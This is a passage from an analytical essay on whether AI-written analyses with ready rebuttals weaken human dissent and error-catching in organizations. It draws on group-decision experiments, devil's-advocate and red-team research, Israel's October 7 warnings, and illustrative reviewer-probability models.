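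Much therefore depends on how precise the replies are. If the reply is that the maintenance records show no closures since 2019, he can see exactly what the analysis checked and that his flood isn't in those records. But a reply that the firm has considered the risk of disruption seems to cover floods and everything else. Vague replies may silence more people than precise ones, although they contain less evidence.

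The figures are invented, and few people do this calculation before a meeting. No known study has measured these beliefs in the same employees before and after they read a list of rebuttals.

### Criticizing a machine's memo

An AI analysis might also reduce the personal downside of objecting, since contradicting a machine can feel less rude than contradicting a colleague. Suppose that ten employees each have a doubt as good as the supervisor's, with personal downsides that run from 1 to 10, and that each speaks only if the expected benefit is greater than the downside. When the benefit is 9, eight speak. When the rebuttals reduce it to 4, only three do. If the downside is 3 points smaller for criticizing a machine's memo than a colleague's, six speak, and a 5-point reduction would bring back all eight. The smaller downside could therefore make up for much or all of the benefit lost to the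 rebuttals.

Some evidence suggests that people do find it easier to raise certain concerns with an algorithm. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues examined whether employees speak up more readily to an algorithm than to a human boss because they find it fairer and safer. The News International reports that employees were more willing to raise analytical concerns with an algorithmic manager, but not emotional ones, largely because an algorithm seemed less political. A flooded dock is an analytical concern, so this finding would apply to it.

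Nixon and colleagues found a similar lack of deference among students who worked with an AI teammate for several weeks. The students used much less language of agreement when replying to the AI than to one another. This doesn't show that they disagreed with the AI more, but it fits the idea that people feel less obliged to be agreeable to a machine.

However, the employees in Wang's study spoke to an algorithm, whereas the supervisor has to speak to his manager about an algorithm's analysis. If she circulates the analysis as a draft from the AI system and asks what is wrong with it, he can criticize it at little risk to himself. If she has already endorsed it, he loses most of that protection. The firm could let him type his objection straight into the system, which would be even easier for him, but then perhaps no manager would ever see it.

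AI can also make people more nervous about speaking up. The News International describes a survey of 203 service employees in which those more aware of AI made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings, apparently because they felt less secure in their jobs and less confident. It also describes a survey of 319 hotel employees in four Chinese cities, in which those more aware of AI spoke up more if they had their managers' support and were eager to learn. Neither survey shows cause and effect, but both are consistent with managers influencing whether employees speak up.

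### When an AI joins the team

In the warehouse example, the AI system writes its analysis before the meeting and doesn't join the conversation. Experiments with AI teammates test a different arrangement, but they show how people treat one another when a machine does much of the talking.

Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues published one such experiment, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 undergraduates worked in 33 groups. Each group had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send a rescue team to a climber stranded near a summit. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student.

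The AI was the most talkative member in each of the 16 groups, although its messages contained less new information than the students'. Students in those groups scored about a third lower than students in all-human groups on responsivity, a measure of how much people respond to what others have written (0.065 against 0.098). They also felt that the group shared influence less equally and had a weaker sense of belonging, though the difference in belonging was only borderline significant. The more an AI talked, the less valued its teammates felt, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 16 groups.

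These findings concern talk and belonging. Software calculates the responsivity score by comparing messages with earlier ones, so a student who answers a remark about the storm probably scores much the same whether they say the storm is close or say it isn't. The students may have disagreed less, agreed less, or both. The paper's title mentions a social cost, but the paper doesn't show that anyone suppressed an objection.

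The consultant Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, raised further problems. The AI ran on a small model limited to 50 tokens per message, or a few dozen words. The researchers never varied how much it talked, so they cannot show that its talkativeness caused the students' reactions. They also had no strong measure of decision quality. The groups with an AI had one fewer person, which could itself change how people respond to one another.

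The effect seems to depend on the AI's design. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment on discussion threads in which people replied to one another 0.48 times each when no AI took part, 0.35 times with a generic AI, and 0.50 times with AI agents that had personas. In the human-only threads, 63 percent of people who posted got no reply at all, compared with 27 percent with the generic AI and 21 percent with the personas. But an employee who raises a concern at work needs someone with authority to hear it, and a prompt reply from an AI could make it look as if someone had.

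Short experiments may also miss changes that take weeks. *Out of sync*, which Nixon, Choi and two colleagues released in October 2026, followed 17 student teams through five weekly chats of about ten minutes each. Every team had an AI teammate, so the study cannot compare teams with and without one. In nine teams, the AI challenged quick agreement by asking what-if questions and bringing up people the team had forgotten. In the other eight, it drew in quiet members and acknowledged contributions the others had overlooked.

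Students rated the challenging AI as more helpful in every session. But teams with the supportive AI began with lower ratings of how well they worked together than teams with the challenging AI, and ended with higher ones. This rating was the study's closest measure of dissent, because one of its three questions asked whether the team had addressed disagreements. The other two asked whether members had combined ideas and built on them, so a team could score well without disagreeing about anything.

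The supportive AI may not have caused the improvement either. Some students called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader," and the teams that found their AI least helpful improved the most. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that those teams may have bonded over a useless teammate. If so, an AI analysis that irritates everyone could strengthen a team's solidarity more than one that everyone admires.

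Zou et al. (2026), in *Beyond Information Retrieval*, came closer to measuring error correction by coding what students did while solving problems in groups. Monitoring and correction made up 8.1 percent of behaviors (47 instances) in groups without generative AI and 5.0 percent (29 instances) in groups with it. Managing conflict was more common in groups with AI, with 26 instances compared with 10. The effects are small, and groups with AI may need fewer corrections if they make fewer mistakes. Students in the same group also influence one another, so a test that treats each behavior as independent will make the differences look more certain than they are.

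### Facts that only one person knows

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like the supervisor's situation. It used a hidden profile, a task in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. In 81 teams, 215 students had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But the 16 facts given to everyone included all of the best candidate's bad points, only one of that candidate's good points, and every good point of the other three. The researchers divided the other 24 facts among the members.

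Some teams had three students and no AI. Others had three students and a chatbot that had all 40 facts and recommended the right candidate. The rest had two students and a chatbot in place of the third. This chatbot had only the third member's facts, which led it to recommend a wrong candidate.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the right candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
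| Privately held facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

The fully informed AI helped a lot, but a team could succeed just by following its recommendation. An AI system that has read only the firm's documents is more like the partly informed one. Teams rejected that AI's wrong advice more than half the time, and they questioned its answers more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed AI did. They also discussed more information than either of the other groups, but they did no better than teams without AI.

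Their skepticism mostly led them back to opinions they already held, so a team can argue with an AI at length and overrule it without finding the fact that matters. All eight teams that got the right answer with the partly informed AI included someone who had favored the best candidate before the discussion. Zercher and colleagues suggest that members distrusted facts that only the AI had, because nobody else could confirm them. The supervisor could face the same distrust, since he may be the only person in the meeting who knows about the flood.

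Zercher and colleagues measured disagreement with the AI, but not disagreement between people. They also recorded which facts people mentioned, which gives some idea of whether the AI's presence kept them quiet. The partly informed AI held eight of the 24 private facts. Even if the teams with this AI mentioned all eight, the 58 percent in the table means that they also mentioned about six of the 16 that the students held, or 36 percent. Teams without AI mentioned 39 percent. If the teams with the AI missed some of its facts, they must have mentioned more of the students' facts. These results show no sign that the AI made people withhold much of what they knew.

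That is encouraging, but the students had several advantages. The researchers had told them that one candidate was best and that each member knew something the others didn't. Each student would also earn a bonus if the team found that candidate. The AI ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and had no replies prepared for the facts they might mention. The supervisor, by contrast, has nobody to tell him that the records omit the flood, and he has just read an answer about what happens if the site goes out of service.

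## What can devil's advocates and red teams still find?

Organizations that can't count on staff to volunteer objections often assign someone to object. In experiments that predate current AI systems, groups with an assigned critic usually made better decisions than groups without one, but sincere dissenters did more to make people reconsider. Much of an assigned critic's value probably came from raising arguments the group had not considered. An AI system can now write and answer most of those arguments, so a critic who works from the same files will find little to add. Devil's advocates and red teams can still find facts that nobody wrote down and notice when a general answer doesn't fit the specific case, though neither helps if the people in charge ignore them.

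### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted for years that assigning dissent could produce its benefits. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments, both published in 2001, that compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate who used exactly the same words.

In one experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Everyone favored a low sum. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but had been written in advance by the researchers. In these messages, two of the others agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

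Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position, and the advocate seemed to have helped them convince themselves that it was right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew she believed her arguments. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted comments in every group. She was a sincere dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in the others, where her real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of her arguments, or known to match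 them. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The advocate's real opinion made no difference, so asking even a believer to play the role removed the benefit.

Nemeth's explanation is that people see an assigned critic as an actor whose mind they can't change, so they have less reason to engage with what the critic says. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, can free others to think for themselves.

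Neither experiment used a task with a correct answer, so they show how dissent affects thinking but not whether it catches errors. The devil's advocate also had to use the same words as the sincere dissenter, so the experiments could not test one of the main ways a real advocate can help, which is to spend a week looking for better arguments.

If Nemeth's results apply to written objections, the 25 objections in the warehouse analysis should do little to make managers reconsider, because nobody at the firm holds them. Managers might even respond as her participants did, by going over the reasons for closure. The analysis makes this easier by printing those reasons under each objection.

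Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar ranking in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations. They formed three-person groups. In some, everyone favored the same option, and in others, one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favored.

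*Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) explains how such experiments work. A group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. It then chooses more articles to read from a list, which includes a one-sentence summary of each article showing which side it supports. An open-minded group should request some articles from both sides.

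According to a review by Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), a devil's advocate helped somewhat to prevent one-sided requests, but real disagreement helped more. Confidence accounted for part of the difference, presumably because people who have just learned that a colleague disagrees are less sure they have found the answer.

### The case for the devil's advocate

Devil's advocacy has fared better in studies that measure the quality of decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. This research usually compared devil's advocacy with the "expert approach," which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing strategy on analyses and proposals from staff experts. A management team that accepts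 an AI system's analysis is doing much the same thing, so Schwenk's result gives it some reason to appoint a critic.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied groups of middle managers doing strategic planning. Some groups sought consensus, some used a devil's advocate, and some used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a counterplan. Both kinds of structured criticism led to better decisions than consensus, with no difference between them. The managers also improved with practice and needed less time.

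Those managers said that criticism had made them reevaluate their own assumptions, which seems to contradict Nemeth. But Schweiger and colleagues compared devil's advocates with consensus, while Nemeth mainly compared them with sincere dissenters. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. The managers' advocates could also develop their own arguments, whereas Nemeth's accomplice followed a script.

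Structured criticism has drawbacks. Schweiger and colleagues found that managers in groups that used it were less willing to accept their groups' decisions, and Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found more personal friction in groups with a devil's advocate. Both effects could slow a plan down when people have to carry it out.

A devil's advocate may also work best when some real disagreement already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that the tendency to keep putting money into a losing choice declined over several rounds of decisions in groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate. The advocate's questions may give a colleague with real doubts an opening to raise them. If an AI analysis has already persuaded everyone, there are no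 doubts for the advocate to bring out.

### What ready rebuttals take away

An advocate who reads the warehouse file before the meeting might think of ten objections and find nine already answered in it. She can then spend her time on the tenth, or on showing that some of the nine answers are bad. But her job has become harder, because she now has to rebut a written answer instead of just raising a question.

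The managers also lose a reason to study the opposing evidence. Kerschreiter and colleagues told some groups they would have to justify their decision in a short essay, and others they would have to refute counterarguments in a written debate. The groups could then request expert articles, five for their decision and five against. A group preparing for a debate should want to know the other side's arguments.

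Among 41 groups of students who discussed shortening college by a year, those expecting to write an essay requested on average 1.48 more articles supporting their view than opposing it. Those expecting a debate requested 0.20 more opposing articles, close to an even balance. But 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants who discussed whether Germany should have a professional army favored supporting articles whichever task they expected. Kerschreiter and colleagues suspected that confidence explained the difference, and another experiment supported this. Expecting to answer the other side led moderately confident groups to read it, but not highly confident ones.

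Before AI, managers who expected hard questions from the board had to work out the answers themselves. One of them might have called the dock to answer the question about the site going out of service. When the AI system supplies the answers, the managers are more like the groups that only had to justify their decision. If the full set of replies also makes them highly confident, they may not look for contrary evidence even when they expect a hostile board. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI-written rebuttals, but an experiment could easily do so by giving half the groups a set of answers before they choose what to read.

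### Facts that only one person holds

Because only the supervisor knows about the flood, the closure decision is a hidden profile, like the pilot task that Zercher and colleagues gave to teams with a chatbot. A smaller example shows why such decisions go wrong. Three people must decide whether to close the second warehouse, and five equally important facts bear on the decision. All three know that closing would save rent and reduce paperwork. Only the accountant knows that the insurer would raise its premium, only the sales manager knows that the largest customer insists on a backup site, and only the supervisor knows that the dock floods.

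Three people each know the same two reasons to close and a different reason not to, so all three favor closing. Together they know two reasons to close and three not to. If they vote before they talk, they will unanimously make the wrong choice, even though each has reasoned sensibly from what they know.

An AI system that has read the insurer's letter and the customer's contract would find two of the three hidden facts. The count would then be two against two, and the flood would decide the question. This is an improvement on three people who never share what they know.

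But suppose the system also answers both facts, by arguing that the firm can negotiate the premium down and that the customer will accept a rented backup. The count now looks like two to nothing in favor of closure, and closure still wins two to one after the supervisor mentions the flood. That is the right decision if the two replies are sound, but if they are weak, the flood should have settled the matter and instead looks like a minor drawback.

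Groups often fail to pool such facts even without AI. In the 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that began this research, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the information, but only 18 percent did when the facts were split among members. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes two causes. First, groups tend to compare preferences and settle on one before they have discussed the facts. Second, facts known to everyone come up more often in discussion because more people can mention them, and people prefer to repeat facts that support their own choice.

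Schulz-Hardt and colleagues developed the pilot task and used it to test whether disagreement helps. Each student studied a share of the facts and chose a candidate alone. The researchers then sorted the students into 135 groups of three according to those choices.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that found the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
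| They disagreed, and nobody had chosen the best | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one had chosen the best | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the most surprising, because disagreement helped even though everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. In one unanimous group, nobody mentioned a single fact about any candidate. While arguing about their favorites, the groups that disagreed also said more about the candidate nobody had chosen. The success rate did not depend on whether one person disagreed with two others or all three disagreed with one another.

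The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, perhaps because few of their groups really disagreed. The 62 percent may also partly reflect ability. A student who picked the best candidate from misleading facts may have been a better judge than the others, because the researchers could not assign that choice at random. Every group also knew that a best candidate existed, as in Zercher and colleagues' version of the task.

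The results suggest that letting everyone read a persuasive analysis before they meet can make a group less likely to find the best option. Suppose that without the analysis, 40 of every 100 groups would start out agreeing on the wrong option, 40 would disagree with nobody right, and 20 would include someone who was right. At the rates in the table, about 26 of the 100 would find the best option. If the analysis moved people toward the same wrong option and the numbers became 80, 15 and 5, only about 13 would. These starting numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out any hidden facts that the analysis reveals. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot with all the facts helped teams far more than any of these differences in opinion could have hurt them. The harm should matter most when the system lacks the deciding fact.

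A devil's advocate can replace some of the missing disagreement. Waddell and colleagues found that groups with an advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile task than groups that discussed freely, but cautioned that the benefit might shrink when the facts are harder to bring together. An essay in The Point argues that an advocate is in a good position to look for information people haven't shared, because she isn't trying to agree with everyone else. At the warehouse firm, the advocate would question the supervisor instead of arguing from the file.

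### Will the AI learn about the dock anyway?

This argument assumes that the AI system cannot get the information the supervisor has, which is becoming less likely as workplace AI systems increasingly search email, chat and operating records as well as formal reports. The crews may have written "send the trucks to the other site until Thursday" in a group chat. Even if they didn't, delivery records might show that arrivals at the remaining dock stop for several days every spring, and a system that detected the gap could flag it for explanation.

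Wider access would reduce the number of facts that only an employee can supply, and some firms may find that their human critics discover much less than they used to. But the system can find a fact only if somebody left a trace of it, and it must also identify that trace as important. If a crew sorts out the diversion by shouting across the yard, the only trace is the gap in deliveries, which could also mean a holiday or a slow week. The facts that remain hidden will tend to be those that people found too ordinary to write down or deliberately kept off the record, for example because a workaround breaks a rule.

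A broad reply such as "site problems are manageable" can also make an analysis seem to cover a fact it doesn't include. Such replies can be good. If the firm has a contract for rented dock space within 24 hours, for up to two weeks, the cause of a closure hardly matters. The contract covers the supervisor's flood, which lasts only a few days, provided the rented docks don't flood in the same week. A reply based on this contract works because it states what the firm will do and how long it can do it.

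A reply that rests on past experience needs more care. Suppose the analysis cites 14 site problems in five years, none of which delayed deliveries by more than a day. If the trucks went to the other warehouse each time, the firm kept delays short by using the building it now plans to close, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems. A devil's advocate could discover this without knowing about the flood, by asking what the 14 cases had in common. Challenging broad replies in this way is probably the most useful thing an outsider can still do with the file alone.

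### Do red teams work?

Official manuals recommend structured challenge more confidently than the evidence supports. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook presents red teaming as a general aid to decisions. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual for intelligence analysts, includes devil's advocacy among its "contrarian" techniques and uses "red team analysis" more narrowly, to mean trying to think as an adversary would. The manuals' instructions for running these exercises aren't evidence that the exercises make judgments more accurate.

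In a RAND report, Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce (2016) found that US intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate whether techniques such as devil's advocacy and red teaming worked. In a small review of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques tended to cover a broader range of outcomes. Considering more outcomes should help analysts avoid surprises, but they can still favor the wrong one.

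In one of the few controlled tests with working analysts, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use the "analysis of competing hypotheses," in which analysts list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The analysts trained in the technique didn't follow every step. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. The study tested only a technique that analysts apply to their own work, so it doesn't show how an independent red team would perform.

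Red teams can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The panel's members already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did, and several of their estimates of Soviet weapons later proved much too high. An organization that always accepted its red team's conclusions would sometimes replace a sound assessment with a worse one.

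None of this work measures how a red team performs against an analysis with prepared rebuttals. A team limited to the same documents would probably find fewer surprises than it once did, for the same reasons a devil's advocate would. A red team's advantage over a single advocate is that it has more people to interview staff and go through raw records.

### The Israeli unit that warned in September 2023

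Israeli military intelligence has had an official devil's advocate for decades. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that its intelligence service had considered unlikely despite many signs of preparation. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and the military set up a unit to analyze competing hypotheses on its recommendation, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely." Over the years it shrank to a handful of staff.

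On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The prevailing view in Israel had been that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel 12, describes how the unit's head disputed this view four times in the preceding weeks:

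- On September 21 he circulated a written note.
- On September 26 he circulated another.
- The same day he made his case in a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment.
- On September 27 he repeated it at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. By his account, the notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. He had noticed a flaw, voiced it and reached the people with the power to act, which are three of the four steps of error correction, at least formally.

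This account comes from a letter he wrote in December 2023, when he had every reason to remember his warnings as clear. He also seems to have predicted a confrontation rather than a mass invasion. Leaders who believed him might have prepared for rocket fire and still left the border exposed. But the Cipher Brief reports that he wrote two assessments that September saying Hamas's outlook had changed, so he was right about the most important assumption.

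Other people had more specific facts. Lawfare describes a young noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. Women who watched the border for the army also reported suspicious activity near the fence, including attempts to knock out cameras. IDA, an American nonprofit that does research for the Defense Department, quotes an email in which "Sergeant V" of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, warned that the Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A senior intelligence officer responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

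So Israel had both kinds of critic discussed here, an assigned one who argued about strategy and sincere ones who reported facts from the field. The field warnings went unheeded even though the critics were sincere. Nemeth's participants had to read the dissenter's messages, but a senior officer whose mind is made up can dismiss an emailed warning with a one-line reply.

Inquiries since then have blamed the use of information more than the lack of it. *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, accepted responsibility for the army's failures when it published its own investigation. A committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed that investigation. *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025) reports that the committee named six main causes.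 They included a flawed organizational culture and a failure to engage with "Jericho Wall," a Hamas attack plan that Israel had obtained, according to Israel National News. The committee concluded that high-quality information had been available before the attack and that professional analysis could have prompted an alert. It noted that senior officers had warned in 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening, and that the army had not changed its readiness or deployment.

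Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers attributed signs of Hamas activity to the group's general concerns. Like the reply that site problems are manageable, this explanation could account for almost any movement in Gaza, so no particular movement could count as evidence against it.

Who is to blame remains in dispute. Swan (2026) reports in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* that in September 2026 the army dismissed the division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary." In court files that Ganot (2026) describes in *'Targeted killing'*, the Gaza intelligence chief argues that he is being blamed for broader failures, while the army cites serious errors before and during the attack. Lawfare also notes a report that Unit 8200, the source of the warnings,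 had itself failed to draw clear conclusions. Warnings often look clearer afterwards than they did at the time, among many other messages.

It can also be reasonable to discount warnings from an official devil's advocate, because a unit whose job is to disagree may raise many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a major attack in any given month is 1 in 100, and that the unit would warn in 90 percent of the months before an attack. If it also warns in 30 percent of quiet months, a warning raises the probability of an attack only to about 3 percent. If it warns in just 5 percent of quiet months, the probability rises to about 15 percent. No public record seems to show how often the unit raised false alarms. But even a commander who thinks a warning is probably wrong could justify a small precaution at 3 percent, such as keeping more soldiers near the border over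 a holiday.

The army has since tried to change its habits. *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (Kempinski, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief of staff honored V, the Unit 8200 officer who had warned of a large surprise attack. Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026) describes a reform meant to end the overconfidence that led senior officers to ignore accurate warnings from junior staff. But Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of intelligence reservists complained to the State Comptroller that rigid adherence to outdated concepts was stifling dissent.

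One part of the reform may work against the rest. Commanders can't read everything under fire, so the new system sends them intelligence only after others have processed and distilled it. But summaries tend to drop details like an odd report from a border observer, and the commander then can't ask about it.

No known account attributes the failure to AI-written rebuttals. Unlike in the flood case, the crucial facts were already in emails and reports, so an AI system with access to them could have collected the warnings and made them harder to dismiss. If officers had instead asked the same system to defend the view that Hamas was deterred, it could have written a calm, well-sourced reply to every warning.

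## What happens to missed errors when every reviewer reads the same analysis?

An organization with five reviewers can fix a flaw if just one of them notices it and someone acts. The number of errors that get through therefore depends on how often all five miss the same flaw. A shared analysis can make that more common, even if each reviewer is as vigilant on average as before. The organization may still end up with fewer errors, because the AI system may have made fewer mistakes in the draft.

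### Five reviewers and one flaw

Suppose five people review a plan separately, and each has a 40 percent chance of catching a given flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent.

Now suppose they all read an AI analysis first. Half the time its rebuttals seem to cover the flaw, as the reply about the site going out of service seems to cover the flood, and each reviewer's chance of catching it falls to 0.1. Half the time the rebuttals don't cover it. The gap is then easier to spot, and each reviewer's chance rises to 0.7. Average vigilance is still 0.4, but the probability that all five miss the flaw is

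(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = (0.590 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.296.

The reviewers now miss almost four times as many flaws. They catch nearly all of the uncovered ones, but this is a small gain, because five independent reviewers already caught 92 percent of them.

A manager who counted objections would see no change, since an average of two reviewers catch each flaw in both cases. Adding reviewers also helps much less when they have all read the analysis. The chance that all ten reviewers miss a flaw is 0.6 percent if they work independently and 17 percent if they have read the analysis. The firm would need 18 reviewers who had read it to miss as few flaws as five who hadn't.

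### When the AI process still wins

Assuming each flawed draft has one flaw, the share of plans that go ahead with a flaw is the share of drafts that are flawed times the chance that every reviewer misses the flaw. That chance is 7.8 percent for human drafts, so if 40 percent of them are flawed, about 3.1 percent of plans go ahead with a flaw (0.40 × 0.078). Because the chance is 29.6 percent for AI drafts, the AI process does better only if fewer than about 10.5 percent of its drafts are flawed (0.031 / 0.296).

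| Who wrote the draft | Flawed drafts | All five miss the flaw | Plans that go ahead flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| AI | 6% | 29.6% | 1.8% |
| AI | 10.5% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| AI | 20% | 29.6% | 5.9% |

If 6 percent of AI-assisted analyses contain serious errors, as in the Anthropic trial, the firm should welcome the AI system even though its reviewers have become much worse at catching the remaining errors. But the firm ends up with nearly twice as many flawed plans as before if the rate is 20 percent, even though the AI has halved the number of flawed drafts.

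These numbers are illustrative, and two assumptions strongly affect the result. One is that human reviewers are independent without AI, which overstates how many flaws they catch as a group, because some flaws are hard for everyone. If each reviewer catches half of all flaws with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.6, the average is still 0.4, but all five miss a flaw 16.9 percent of the time. The break-even rate for AI drafts then rises to about 23 percent, so the system with 20 percent flawed drafts performs better.

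The other assumption is that the rebuttals cover only half of the flaws. An AI system that fixes every flaw it can recognize will tend to leave the ones its rebuttals wrongly dismiss. If the rebuttals covered all the remaining flaws, reviewers would miss 59 percent of them and the break-even rate would fall to 5.3 percent, so even the system with flaws in 6 percent of its drafts would lose. A falling flaw rate is therefore reassuring only if the firm also knows which kinds of flaws remain.

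An organization could estimate the share of flawed drafts by having outsiders redo a random sample of human and AI analyses from the raw records. It could also keep each reviewer's comments to compare which errors each one caught. The flaws that everyone missed are much harder to count, unless they later cause visible damage or the organization planted them.

Capture-recapture, a standard workaround, estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. Given 100 flaws, two independent reviewers from the example would find 40 each, with 16 in common, and the formula 40 × 40 / 16 correctly gives 100. Two reviewers who had read the analysis would also find 40 each, but with 25 in common, so the formula would give only 64. Together they would find 55 flaws, so the firm would think nine remained when there were 45.

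### Information cascades

Nobody in this example copies anyone else. Reviewers who can see one another's decisions may also go wrong by copying them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, describes how this can happen. In the simplest version of their model, people take turns accepting or rejecting something. Each person has some private evidence that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

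1. The first person follows their own evidence.
2. The second can work out what that evidence was. If it agrees with their own, they make the same choice, and if it conflicts, they toss a coin.
3. If the first two both accepted, the third accepts too, even with evidence against, because two acceptances outweigh one contrary sign.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have accepted either way, so the third acceptance carries no information. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also accepts, as does everyone after that.

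In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and later people follow the earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way. If each person's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice in about 25 percent of cases, however many people take part. If nine people instead each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong about 10 percent of the time.

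An AI analysis can start a cascade before any person has decided. Suppose two options are equally likely to be right, the AI picks the right one 80 percent of the time, and each of five managers has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. Each manager in turn should side with the AI even if her own evidence disagrees, because the AI is more reliable than she is. All five therefore approve the AI's choice for sound reasons, but their evidence has no effect on the decision, and the firm is right 80 percent of the time, the same as with no review. If the managers had disclosed their evidence, the firm could have overruled the AI whenever at least four of them disagreed with it. It would then have been right 88 percent of the time, provided that the managers' errors were independent of one another and of the AI's.

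Bikhchandani and his coauthors pointed out that cascades are also fragile, because everyone can tell how little evidence they rest on. One photograph of the flooded dock, sent to all five managers, could reverse the decision. A reversal is less likely if each manager thinks the other four signatures came from separate investigations.

Reviewers who all read the same analysis could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. In a classic cascade, people watch one another, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on crowd forecasting, describes AI as a new kind of social influence in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) adds that a public record of decisions can hide whether people made the same mistake separately or copied it. To tell the difference, an organization has to record what each person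 thought at first and when they saw other people's views.

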